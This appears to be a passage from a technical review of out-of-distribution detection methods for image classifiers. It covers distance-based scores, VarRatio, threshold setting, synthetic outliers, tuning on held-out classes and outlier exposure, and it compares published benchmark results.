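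The classes share one covariance matrix partly because there is too little data for separate ones. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, and a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so one class has too few pictures to estimate a usable matrix. Sharing also has a theoretical basis, because if each class's features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form that the classifier already uses. This makes Gaussian features plausible but doesn't prove that a trained network has them.

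With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the plain score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Lee and colleagues raised this to 99.1% by nudging each picture before scoring it and combining the distances from several layers. But the developer has to set the size of the nudge and the weight of each layer. Lee and colleagues proposed tuning these on sample outliers or, if none are to be used, on adversarial examples, which are ID pictures altered slightly to mislead the classifier. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, point out that the developer still has to decide how strongly to alter the pictures to make these examples. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that suitable strengths may be known for research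 datasets but are hard to find for new data.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A class mean can be a poor summary of its class. If a class contains cars photographed from the front and from the side, its mean may lie between two clusters, where there are no cars. An outlier that lands there gets a low Mahalanobis score.

The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It first scales every feature vector to length 1:

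z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

It then sorts the training examples by their distance from z and uses the distance to the k-th nearest, z₍ₖ₎, as the OOD score:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

An outlier between the two clusters of cars now gets a high score. But the developer has to choose k and store features for the whole training set, which take up about 10 GB for ImageNet and a network with 2,048 features. With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training picture can give an outlier a low score. If k is larger than the number of examples in a rare class, pictures from that class get high scores even though they aren't outliers.

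### VarRatio, a score with no constant to tune

Lee and Kang needed a score that nobody had tuned, as a baseline for measuring what tuning adds. Their VarRatio scales the features to length 1, computes the Mahalanobis distances d_c to all the classes, and combines the smallest with their variance:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

A typical ID example is close to one class and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot. An outlier may be about equally far from all the classes. The table illustrates this for a made-up classifier with three classes.

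| Input | Squared distances | Smallest | Variance | VarRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 2, 30, 34 | 2 | 202.7 | −4.6 |
| Unusual truck | 12, 40, 44 | 12 | 202.7 | −2.8 |
| Apple | 12, 14, 16 | 12 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The Mahalanobis score is 12 for both the unusual truck and the apple, so it cannot separate them. The truck's unusual features are unrelated to the differences between the classes, so they add the same 10 to all three distances and leave their variance unchanged. VarRatio therefore still ranks the truck well below the apple.

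An earlier score combined the same two quantities as min d_c − α Var d_c, where α is a constant whose best value depends on the scale of the features. Lee and Kang found best values of 0.0761 and 0.0073 for two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The logarithms remove this dependence. Multiplying the features used to measure the distances by λ multiplies every d_c by λ² and the variance by λ⁴, so every score changes by −2 log λ and the scores keep the same order.

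Lee and Kang compared VarRatio with other scores on 11 ImageNet and six CIFAR-100 networks. The table shows average AUROCs, and "Mahalanobis++" is the Mahalanobis score computed on features scaled to length 1.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.2% | 85.2% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 89.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
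| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 92.3% | 75.4% | 81.2% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 93.8% | 76.5% | 82.8% |

VarRatio did best in three of the four columns, even though the nearest-neighbour score had the unfair advantage of a k chosen on the test outliers. But MSP did better than VarRatio on near-OOD classes for CIFAR-100. VarRatio's formula also implicitly sets the variance's exponent to 1, though other values are possible. Choosing that exponent and one further constant on the test outliers would have raised the ImageNet average by only 0.5 points.

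The choice of network affects detection at least as much as the choice of scoring formula. The energy score's average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% over the 11 ImageNet networks, and VarRatio's from 81.5% to 94.6%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, and found that average detection performance first rose and then fell as accuracy on the known classes increased, so the most accurate classifier is not necessarily the best choice.

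A developer who can retrain the classifier has other options that don't require outliers for tuning. Techapanurak and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with one that compares only the direction of the features with a learned direction for each class, and used the best match as the detection score. This lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.0% to 78.5%, so they suggest keeping the ordinary classifier for the labels and using the new one only for detection. Macêdo and colleagues made the logits depend only on distances to learned class centres, and report no loss of accuracy.

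### A threshold from held-out ID data

A developer can set a threshold for any of these scores using ID data alone. Suppose they sort the scores of 1,000 held-out ID examples from low to high and flag every input whose score is higher than the 951st. A new example from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions in the order, and 50 of those are above the threshold. The probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

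This guarantee holds for any score, even a random number. It is an average over the held-out sets the developer might have drawn. The true false-alarm rate of a given threshold will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5% with 1,000 held-out examples, and within about two points with 100. The rate can differ between classes, and the guarantee no longer applies if the ID data change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner.

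The examples used to set the threshold also have to be held out from the network's training. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for a nearest-neighbour score from the distances between examples in a reference dataset. If the network was trained on that dataset, its examples will probably lie closer together than new in-distribution examples do, so the threshold will be too low and cause more false alarms than intended.

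The false-alarm rate doesn't show how many outliers the detector will catch. Lee and Kang tested VarRatio on a ResNet-50 with a threshold that 5% of ID examples exceed. The detector missed 5% of the textures, 25% of the iNaturalist plants and 68% of the hand-checked pictures in NINCO.

Counting alarms after deployment does not show whether a detector catches most outliers or only about a third of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers. The detector raises about 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. It also catches about 95 outliers if they are like the textures, for a total of 590 alarms, or about 32 if they are like the NINCO pictures, for a total of 527. The gap of 63 is no larger than the uncertainty in the number of false alarms. To estimate the share of outliers caught, somebody has to identify real outliers among the inputs, including those the detector accepted.

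### Synthetic outliers

Training on outliers made from ID data spares the developer from collecting real ones and removing known objects from them. Virtual Outlier Synthesis, introduced in *VOS* (2022), works on the features during training:

1. It fits a Gaussian to recent features of each known class.
2. It draws random points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely ones.
3. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes the energy scores of these points away from those of real ID features.

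The quality of the virtual outliers depends on how well the Gaussians fit the data. If a class consists of two clusters, a single Gaussian covers both, so most of the outliers lie around the outer edge and few fall in the gap between the clusters. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, drops the Gaussian assumption. It selects the training features with the largest nearest-neighbour distances, which lie where the data are sparse, and adds random noise to them. It then keeps the resulting points that lie farthest from the training data.

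Both methods follow the strict rule as long as the developer also sets their constants without outliers. Du varied four constants for VOS: the number of points kept per class, the number of recent features stored, the weight of the extra loss term and the training step at which synthesis begins. NPOS needs a noise level and the number of points to keep at each stage, among others. Too little noise can leave the synthetic points among the known examples. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS to train classifiers that learn new classes over time, warns that some of the outliers NPOS generates lie within the training data. Training on such points teaches the network to flag familiar inputs.

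Training on synthetic outliers also assumes that unknown classes will appear just outside the known ones in feature space. That is a reasonable guess for many near-OOD classes, but training on points outside a known cluster doesn't help detect a class whose features fall inside it.

### Tuning on held-out known classes

The remaining problem is how to set constants such as k without outliers. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of tuning outliers matters. They tuned several detectors on different outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark and measured FPR95 on the test datasets. With both networks they tried, the results varied so much that the ranking of the detectors could change. A developer's choice of tuning outliers may therefore affect which detector they pick.

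Their alternative uses some of the known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones:

1. Choose M known classes at random and train a new copy of the classifier on the rest.
2. Repeat this for several random choices of M classes.
3. Search for the constants that best separate the held-out classes from the others, averaged over all the copies.
4. Do the same for other values of M, and keep the constants that do best on newly drawn samples of pictures.
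5. Use those constants with the original classifier, which trained on every class.

In symbols, step 3 minimises

ℓ(φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ L(φ; network i, sample j)

where φ stands for the constants, N is the number of copies, S is the number of samples drawn for each copy, and L is the negative of the AUROC. A small M keeps the copies similar to the original classifier but provides few kinds of stand-in outlier, and a large M does the reverse. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues held out one to five classes with ten random choices each, which meant training 50 networks. CIFAR-100 took 80 networks and ImageNet 30.

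Like other class splits, the method follows the strict rule. Techapanurak and colleagues describe an earlier ensemble that also trained on held-out classes as if they were outliers, but its developers set its constants on a real outlier dataset.

Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on random-noise images and on adversarial examples, using five detectors. One was the nearest-neighbour score, and the other four change the features before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large values, ASH removes small ones, and VRA and PLF apply more flexible functions. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as ID data, averaged over six outlier datasets.

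| Detector | Constants | Noise images | Adversarial examples | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Held-out classes helped most with VRA and PLF, which have the most constants to tune and did very badly when tuned on noise. But none of the more flexible detectors did better than the nearest-neighbour score, which hardly depended on the tuning method here. The choice of k mattered more in a test with ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist plants as outliers, where the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was 63.8% when k was tuned on noise, 86.4% with adversarial examples and 86.0% with held-out classes.

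On ImageNet, the advantage of held-out classes was less consistent. According to the paper's text, PLF with a ResNet-50 did best with held-out classes on all five outlier datasets, but the paper's table shows this for only three. ASH did better with adversarial examples on four of the five.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their results with those of the same detectors tuned on OpenOOD's validation outliers, and concluded that their method causes no appreciable loss. Many of the comparisons support this, but not all. On CIFAR-10, PLF's near-OOD AUROC was 86.8% with held-out classes and 89.7% with real outliers. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, near-OOD detection was slightly better with held-out classes in eight of ten comparisons, but far-OOD detection was worse in all ten, by up to 3.4 points.

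Mondal and colleagues expected that tuning a detector on difficult stand-ins would also prepare it for easier outliers. The far-OOD results suggest that this works only partly, since a held-out dog breed provides little information about how to detect a texture. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to their method, because the validation outliers for ImageNet came from the same dataset as one of the three far-OOD test sets.

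The choice of M is another weak point. The published ImageNet-200 results use ten held-out classes, although 30 would have raised the average AUROC by about 0.9 points for ASH, PLF and the nearest-neighbour score. Lee and Kang tried the method on CIFAR-100 to set α in the earlier version of their score, but the result fell short of VarRatio, and the chosen α varied tenfold between class splits. Retraining large models is also expensive. A developer with a limited budget may do better with VarRatio or the plain Mahalanobis score, which need no such tuning.

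### The objection to classifiers trained on known classes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem than the choice of constants. A classifier that tells cats from dogs needs only features that differ between the two, so it may compute nothing that shows an airplane to be a machine. If an airplane happens to have the features that mark dogs, its picture lands among the dogs in feature space and the classifier confidently labels it a dog. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual for the training data, and MSP depends on whether the model is unsure which known label applies. Neither measures whether the picture comes from a different distribution.

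To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of them correctly, but the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Changing a detector's threshold or constants cannot separate dogs from cats where their features overlap. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

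Even when the features distinguish outliers from ID data, ID data alone may not be enough to identify which features matter. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the outliers themselves to choose the most informative directions in feature space, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others.

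MSP also has trouble with ambiguous pictures of known classes. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several known classes, so the classifier rightly gives no single label high confidence. Confidence-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60% when separating such pictures from a set of unknown classes. Li and colleagues also report that a text model accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. This is weaker evidence because one of them, SNLI, has the same three labels as the model's training data, so a definition based on the label set would count much of it as ID.

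More ID data does not solve the problem. Some methods flag inputs for which several plausible versions of a model give different predictions. With enough ID data, the versions converge and give the same predictions even on outliers, so the methods no longer flag them. Describing the ID data more accurately does not necessarily help either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with a generic one, detection steadily improved even though the fit to the ID features got worse.

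The reason is visible in Bayes' rule. If a share π of inputs are outliers, then

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = π p_out(x) / ((1 − π) p_in(x))

Whether an input is likely to be an outlier depends on both the ID distribution, p_in, and the outlier distribution, p_out, but ID data can only reveal p_in. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 for ID data and on 2 for outliers. A detector that models the ID data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that flags only large positive values gets 92.1%, even though it models the ID data incorrectly.

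The same example also supports the ID-only approach. If the outliers are centred on −2 instead, the first detector still reaches 85.5%, while the second falls to 7.9%. The first detector isn't the best for either case, but it works in both, so a developer who doesn't know which side the outliers will appear on has good reason to prefer it.

A similar reply applies to the paper's main comparison, a linear classifier trained on both ID data and outliers from the test dataset. ID-only scores fall well short of it, but much of its lead may come from training on that particular dataset. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments, a linear score fitted on outliers from the test dataset reached 98.9%, compared with 89.1% for VarRatio. On datasets left out of the fit, the linear score reached 91.7%, so only about a quarter of its lead remained.

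Developers can remove some causes of poor results for ID-only detectors, such as the leaked memo class in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, but a gap caused by missing features remains even on a clean benchmark.

None of these replies helps with the dogs that look like cats. The yardstick is more informative there. If a linear classifier trained on the outliers still fails, the features lack the necessary information, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. Networks trained on more classes and more data have richer features, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally improves detection. Yet even the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on web-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% on difficult unknown classes.

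## Training on a set of known outliers

A network trained only on in-distribution (ID) data cannot learn what outliers look like. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, also trains the network on examples of outliers.

### The loss

An ordinary classifier learns from a labelled picture by reducing −log p_y, where p_y is the probability it gives to the correct class y. An outlier has no correct class, so the training target is a uniform prediction, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The full loss is

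L = mean of (−log p_y) over the ID data + λ · mean of (−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ) over the exposure set

The second mean is the cross-entropy between the uniform prediction and the network's prediction. The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for pictures and 1 for text.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives an apple a probability of 0.91 for "automobile" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The apple's cross-entropy is then

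−(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01) / 10 = 4.15

A uniform prediction gives a cross-entropy of −log 0.1 = 2.30, the lowest possible value. With λ at 0.5, the apple adds 2.08 to the loss, and training can reduce that to 1.15. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/K, which is 0.81 for "automobile" and −0.09 for each of the other classes. Each training step therefore lowers the "automobile" logit and raises the other nine, until all ten are equal.

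The detector can still use MSP as its score. Before exposure, the apple's OOD score was −0.91, which is low enough for the detector to accept the apple as a truck. If training succeeds completely, the score rises to −0.10.

### What the network learns from it

The loss also determines what confidence means after exposure. Take pictures of a certain kind that all belong to class y when they appear in the ID data, and suppose they are r times as common in the exposure set as in the ID data. The prediction with the lowest loss on such pictures gives class y a probability of

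p_y = (1 + λr/K) / (1 + λr)

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the confidence is 1 if the exposure set contains no such pictures, 0.70 if they are as common there as in the ID data, and 0.18 if they are 20 times as common there. Low confidence therefore indicates that a picture is more typical of the exposure set than of the ID data. This comparison is close to the ratio given by Bayes' rule, but it uses the exposure set in place of the real outliers.

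The loss sets no target for pictures unlike anything in either set. The network's confidence on them depends on how it generalises from its training examples, which only a test on other outliers can measure.

The formula also shows how known objects in the exposure set harm detection. If dogs are as common there as in the ID data, the best prediction for a dog has a confidence of only 70%, and the detector will have more trouble telling dogs from outliers. A few dogs among millions of other pictures do little harm, because r is then small.

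### The 2018 experiments

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network normally for 100 passes over the data, then fine-tuned a copy with the exposure loss for ten more passes. The exposure set was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, but the fine-tuning used only about 1% of it. Its images were too small for classifiers trained on larger images, so the researchers used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes for those classifiers.

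The table shows FPR95 with outliers as the positive class, so it measures false alarms. Each figure is an average over eight or nine outlier datasets and ten runs.

| ID data | MSP | MSP after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenery) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Training on known outliers also helped with text. When a classifier of newsgroup posts caught 90% of the outliers, it wrongly flagged 42.4% of in-distribution examples without this training and 4.9% after training with Wikipedia sentences as the known outliers.

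The researchers kept the test outliers out of both training and tuning. They chose λ using outliers they made themselves, such as random noise, averages of two in-distribution images, and in-distribution images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. They used the same λ for every image dataset, whereas some earlier work tuned a separate detector for each kind of test outlier.

However, the averages in the table hide large differences between test sets. For CIFAR-100, exposure lowered FPR95 from 50.4% to 13.8% on the three sets of computer-generated noise or blobs, but only from 70.0% to 53.3% on the five sets of photographs.

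The gain was smallest on some of the outliers that most resembled the ID data. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 62.1%, and AUROC rose by 0.3 points. For a scenery classifier tested on 69 new types of scene, FPR95 rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. But FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, and from 67.3% to 11.6% for a Tiny ImageNet classifier tested on 800 other ImageNet classes. So exposure can help against near-OOD classes, but a good average over many datasets doesn't guarantee that it will.

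### Variety matters more than size

In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the number of classes in the exposure set mattered much more than the number of pictures. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. It was 78.5% with ten exposure classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved. Using 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked almost as well as using the full supply.

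The outliers in the exposure set should also not be too easy to recognise. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the outliers to look more like the ID text. Without this step, a network could reduce its loss by learning a superficial cue, such as a difference in formatting, that would be useless against other outliers. Giving more weight to outliers that were hard for the network to detect made it better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise.

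Adding outlier exposure by fine-tuning takes less compute, but training with outliers from the start can work better. On CIFAR-10, training from the start lowered FPR95 to 6.2%, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning. It also lowered the classification error to 4.3%, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary network and 5.3% for the fine-tuned one.

The choice of score also matters. Exposure trains all K probabilities to be equal on outliers, but MSP uses only the largest. Using the cross-entropy to the uniform prediction as the score includes all of them, and it nearly halved FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet, from 14.0% to 7.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, FPR95 fell only from 9.5% to 9.0%.

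Outlier exposure can also be used on models that are not classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable a picture is. After training on CIFAR-10, the network assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures, so its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%. They then added a loss that penalised the network unless it assigned outliers a lower probability than ID pictures by a fixed margin, which raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

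### How separate the outliers were

For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the images in the exposure set that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. A CIFAR-10 classifier may therefore have trained on other pictures of apples before it was tested on the apples in CIFAR-100.

The remaining pictures can also show known classes, such as dogs and trucks, which hurts the detector's results. The two kinds of overlap bias the result in opposite directions, and the published averages don't show which effect was larger. The experiments therefore cannot establish how well exposure works on entirely new classes.

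The larger exposure set has a similar weakness. The researchers removed the pictures in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from the 22,000-class version, but the larger version has many near-duplicates of the standard classes. One is "police dog," which Bitterwolf and colleagues found to be full of German shepherds, a standard class.

The 2018 results are still useful despite these overlaps. For example, the house-number classifier improved on emojis and letters, and photographs from the web are unlikely to include close matches for either. The results on CIFAR's near-OOD classes, however, need a cleaner test.

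The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark had a more serious problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built version 1.5, the outliers used for training shared classes with those used for testing, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". A detector could do well by recognising classes it had been trained to reject.

### How to filter an exposure set

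For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues built an exposure set for CIFAR called TIN-597, whose classes do not appear in the tests. The procedure works for any labelled collection:

1. List every class that must stay out of the exposure set. This includes the known classes, the test classes and the classes used for tuning. For CIFAR, the list covers both CIFAR datasets, because each supplies outliers for the other, as well as Tiny ImageNet.
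2. Start from a large collection with class labels, in this case the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.
3. Remove the classes that also appear in another dataset from the same collection, in this case the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.
4. Search for classes that are related in meaning to the remaining entries on the list. Zhang and colleagues used WordNet for this and removed another 203 classes, leaving 597.

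Searching by meaning finds overlaps that comparing names would miss. For instance, WordNet lists cocker spaniels under dogs, so a developer can exclude them even though the class name does not contain the word "dog".

A picture labelled "park bench" may still show a dog, so the developer should inspect a random sample by eye as well as filtering by label. Even after filtering, TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, so a network may do well on the Tiny ImageNet test set just by recognising ImageNet pictures.

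Training on known outliers gets harder as the classifier's label set grows. For ImageNet-200, a benchmark with 200 known classes, Zhang and colleagues used the other 800 ImageNet classes as training outliers. For the benchmark with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they provided no training outliers because they found it hard to collect images that did not overlap with the test outliers.

### Results with separate classes

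The table shows AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5, each averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18. For comparison, the last column gives a strong result from a method that needs no exposure set.

| ID data and outliers | MSP | Outlier exposure | Strong method without exposure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% (RotPred) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) |
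| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% (largest logit) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 85.7% (G-ODIN) |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 84.8% | 84.1% (RegMixup with MSP) |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 89.0% | 94.5% (NPOS) |

RotPred trains the network to predict a picture's rotation as well as its class. LogitNorm scales the logits to a fixed length during training, so the network cannot become more confident just by making them all larger. G-ODIN splits the network's confidence into two separately learned parts, and RegMixup adds blends of two ID pictures to the training data. NPOS makes synthetic outliers from the ID features.

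Exposure had the highest near-OOD result in all three benchmarks but trailed other methods on far-OOD classes each time. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD classes, it did slightly worse than plain MSP. This is surprising because far-OOD classes are usually easier. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the exposure set resembles Tiny ImageNet, one of CIFAR's near-OOD test sets, but not the far-OOD test sets.

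A rough calculation suggests how much this similarity matters for CIFAR-100. Exposure raised the near-OOD figure, which averages the results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, by eight points. In the 2018 experiments, a CIFAR-100 classifier gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. If the gain was about as small here, almost all of the improvement came from Tiny ImageNet, where AUROC must have risen by about 16 points. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues measured a 15-point gain for the same pair of datasets when the exposure and test outliers also shared no classes but came from one source.

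So keeping the classes separate does not remove the advantage of exposure, but much of the remaining advantage on CIFAR-100 may come from a shared source. The advantage on ImageNet-200 is less likely to have that cause, because the ID data also come from ImageNet. It is also much smaller, at 1.5 points over MSP and 0.7 over RegMixup.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes three later methods that also train on outliers. MCD gives the network several classification layers and trains them to give different predictions for outliers. UDG groups the pictures in an unlabelled mixture and picks out those that are probably outliers. MixOE blends ID pictures with outliers and trains the network to become steadily less confident as the outlier's share of the blend grows. None did better than the original method on the near-OOD classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. UDG also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200's known classes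 from 86.4% to 68.1%, while the original method lowered it by about half a point.

### Why the gain shrinks on harder tasks

Wang and colleagues found a sharper contrast between small benchmarks and more demanding ones. For the demanding tests, they trained ResNet-50 networks with two exposure sets, Places (scenery) and YFCC15M (about 15 million photographs). They used the largest logit as the score, and the table gives the AUROC on an easy and a hard set of unknown classes.

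| Known classes | No exposure | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

Training on outliers from Places improved detection slightly on ImageNet but made it worse in the other three tests. Training on YFCC15M made it worse in all four. Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure at scale, but scale cannot be the whole explanation, since the bird dataset has only 200 classes. The bird result is better explained by the unknown classes also being birds, because training on pictures of kitchens and beaches does little to help a network recognise an unfamiliar species of sparrow.

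To test whether similarity explains the results, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between each set of test outliers and the exposure set. They computed features for all the pictures, scaled them to length 1, and found the k exposure pictures nearest to each test outlier. The distance between the datasets is the average over all N test outliers:

D = (1/(Nk)) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(zᵢ, zᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of test outlier i, and zᵢⱼ is that of its j-th nearest exposure picture. Detection got worse as D increased, on both the small and the larger benchmarks. A second distance measure gave the same pattern. The nearest neighbours of the test outliers tended to be exposure pictures on the small benchmarks, but were often ID pictures on the larger ones.

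This evidence is a correlation across datasets that differ in other ways too. A more direct comparison keeps the classifier and the tests the same and changes only the exposure set. Wang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the largest logit as the score:

| Exposure set | Six outlier datasets | Four class splits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 300,000 random images | 98.6% | 93.6% |
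| YFCC15M | 97.6% | 88.6% |

Both exposure sets helped when the known and unknown classes came from separate datasets. On the class splits, where the known and unknown classes are more alike, the smaller set raised the average AUROC by three points and the much larger one lowered it by almost two, so having more images did not make up for having less suitable ones.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, exposure barely changed the average over the same six datasets (79.6% with it, 79.8% without). Detection improved from 85.2% to 94.3% on house numbers and from 79.3% to 88.4% on textures, but fell from 81.6% to 73.2% on a dataset of resized scenery. A developer who tested only on house numbers and textures would have overestimated the benefit of exposure.

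Exposure sets that contain objects from the classifier's own classes may add to the problem for classifiers with many classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet object in almost 60% of a sample of Places pictures. Training on such pictures as outliers lowers the network's confidence on objects it is supposed to recognise. A classifier with ten classes is much less likely to have this problem, because most photographs show none of its classes. Wang and colleagues' distance measure does not separate this effect from the effect of distance.

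### Digits and familiar objects with a new appearance

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues used the cleaner exposure set, TIN-597, to look for side effects. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with outlier exposure and three times without it, then tested the models on six sets of unknown classes.

Exposure helped on most of the six. The researchers think handwritten digits were an exception because they are so different from the photographs in the exposure set. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since exposure to photographs helped the 2018 house-number classifier detect emojis, which are also unlike photographs. In that experiment, though, the ID data were house numbers, and any cue that separated them from photographs could also separate them from emojis. A cue that separates CIFAR-10 objects from other objects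 might not separate them from digits.

The other side effect was that accuracy fell by more than ten points on familiar objects with a changed appearance. The test set combined blurred, noisy or otherwise altered CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures of the same classes from other datasets. A plain classifier might label a blurred dog correctly with modest confidence. But if the blurred dog looks more like the exposure pictures than like the sharp dogs in the ID data, a network trained with exposure gives it a nearly uniform prediction, and small errors can then decide the label.

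Part of the loss may come from the choice of datasets. Two of the three test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain pictures from ImageNet, which is also the source of TIN-597. The network may have learned to be unconfident about pictures from ImageNet, whatever they show. But this cannot explain a loss on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, because those come from the same source as the ID data.

The usual tests do not reveal this drawback, since outlier exposure lowered accuracy on unaltered ID pictures by only about half a point in Zhang and colleagues' runs. A developer whose system will have to handle fog, worn lenses or new cameras should measure accuracy on such pictures before and after outlier exposure. If they are hard to collect, blurred and darkened copies of held-out ID pictures are a reasonable substitute.

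### Adding an outlier class

Instead of training the network to make a uniform prediction on outliers, one can give it an extra class for them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than outlier exposure without an extra class. Li and colleagues illustrated a risk of this approach by training a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as example outliers, and testing it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network put bottles and cans in the outlier class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

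This test is demanding because it uses only two kinds of outlier, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure kept improving as the number of outlier classes rose to about 30. The test shows what happens when the exposure set leaves out an entire region around a known class, which can also happen with a larger set.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, obtained a very different result with photographs of apple leaves. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, had to label each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The exposure set was 1,600 general pictures rather than outliers from orchards. They came from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's standard classes that existing classifiers tend to label with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from three other datasets. The table gives the AUROC on each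 dataset and, in the last column, the average accuracy over the five known classes.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes/no outputs, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Explicit outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

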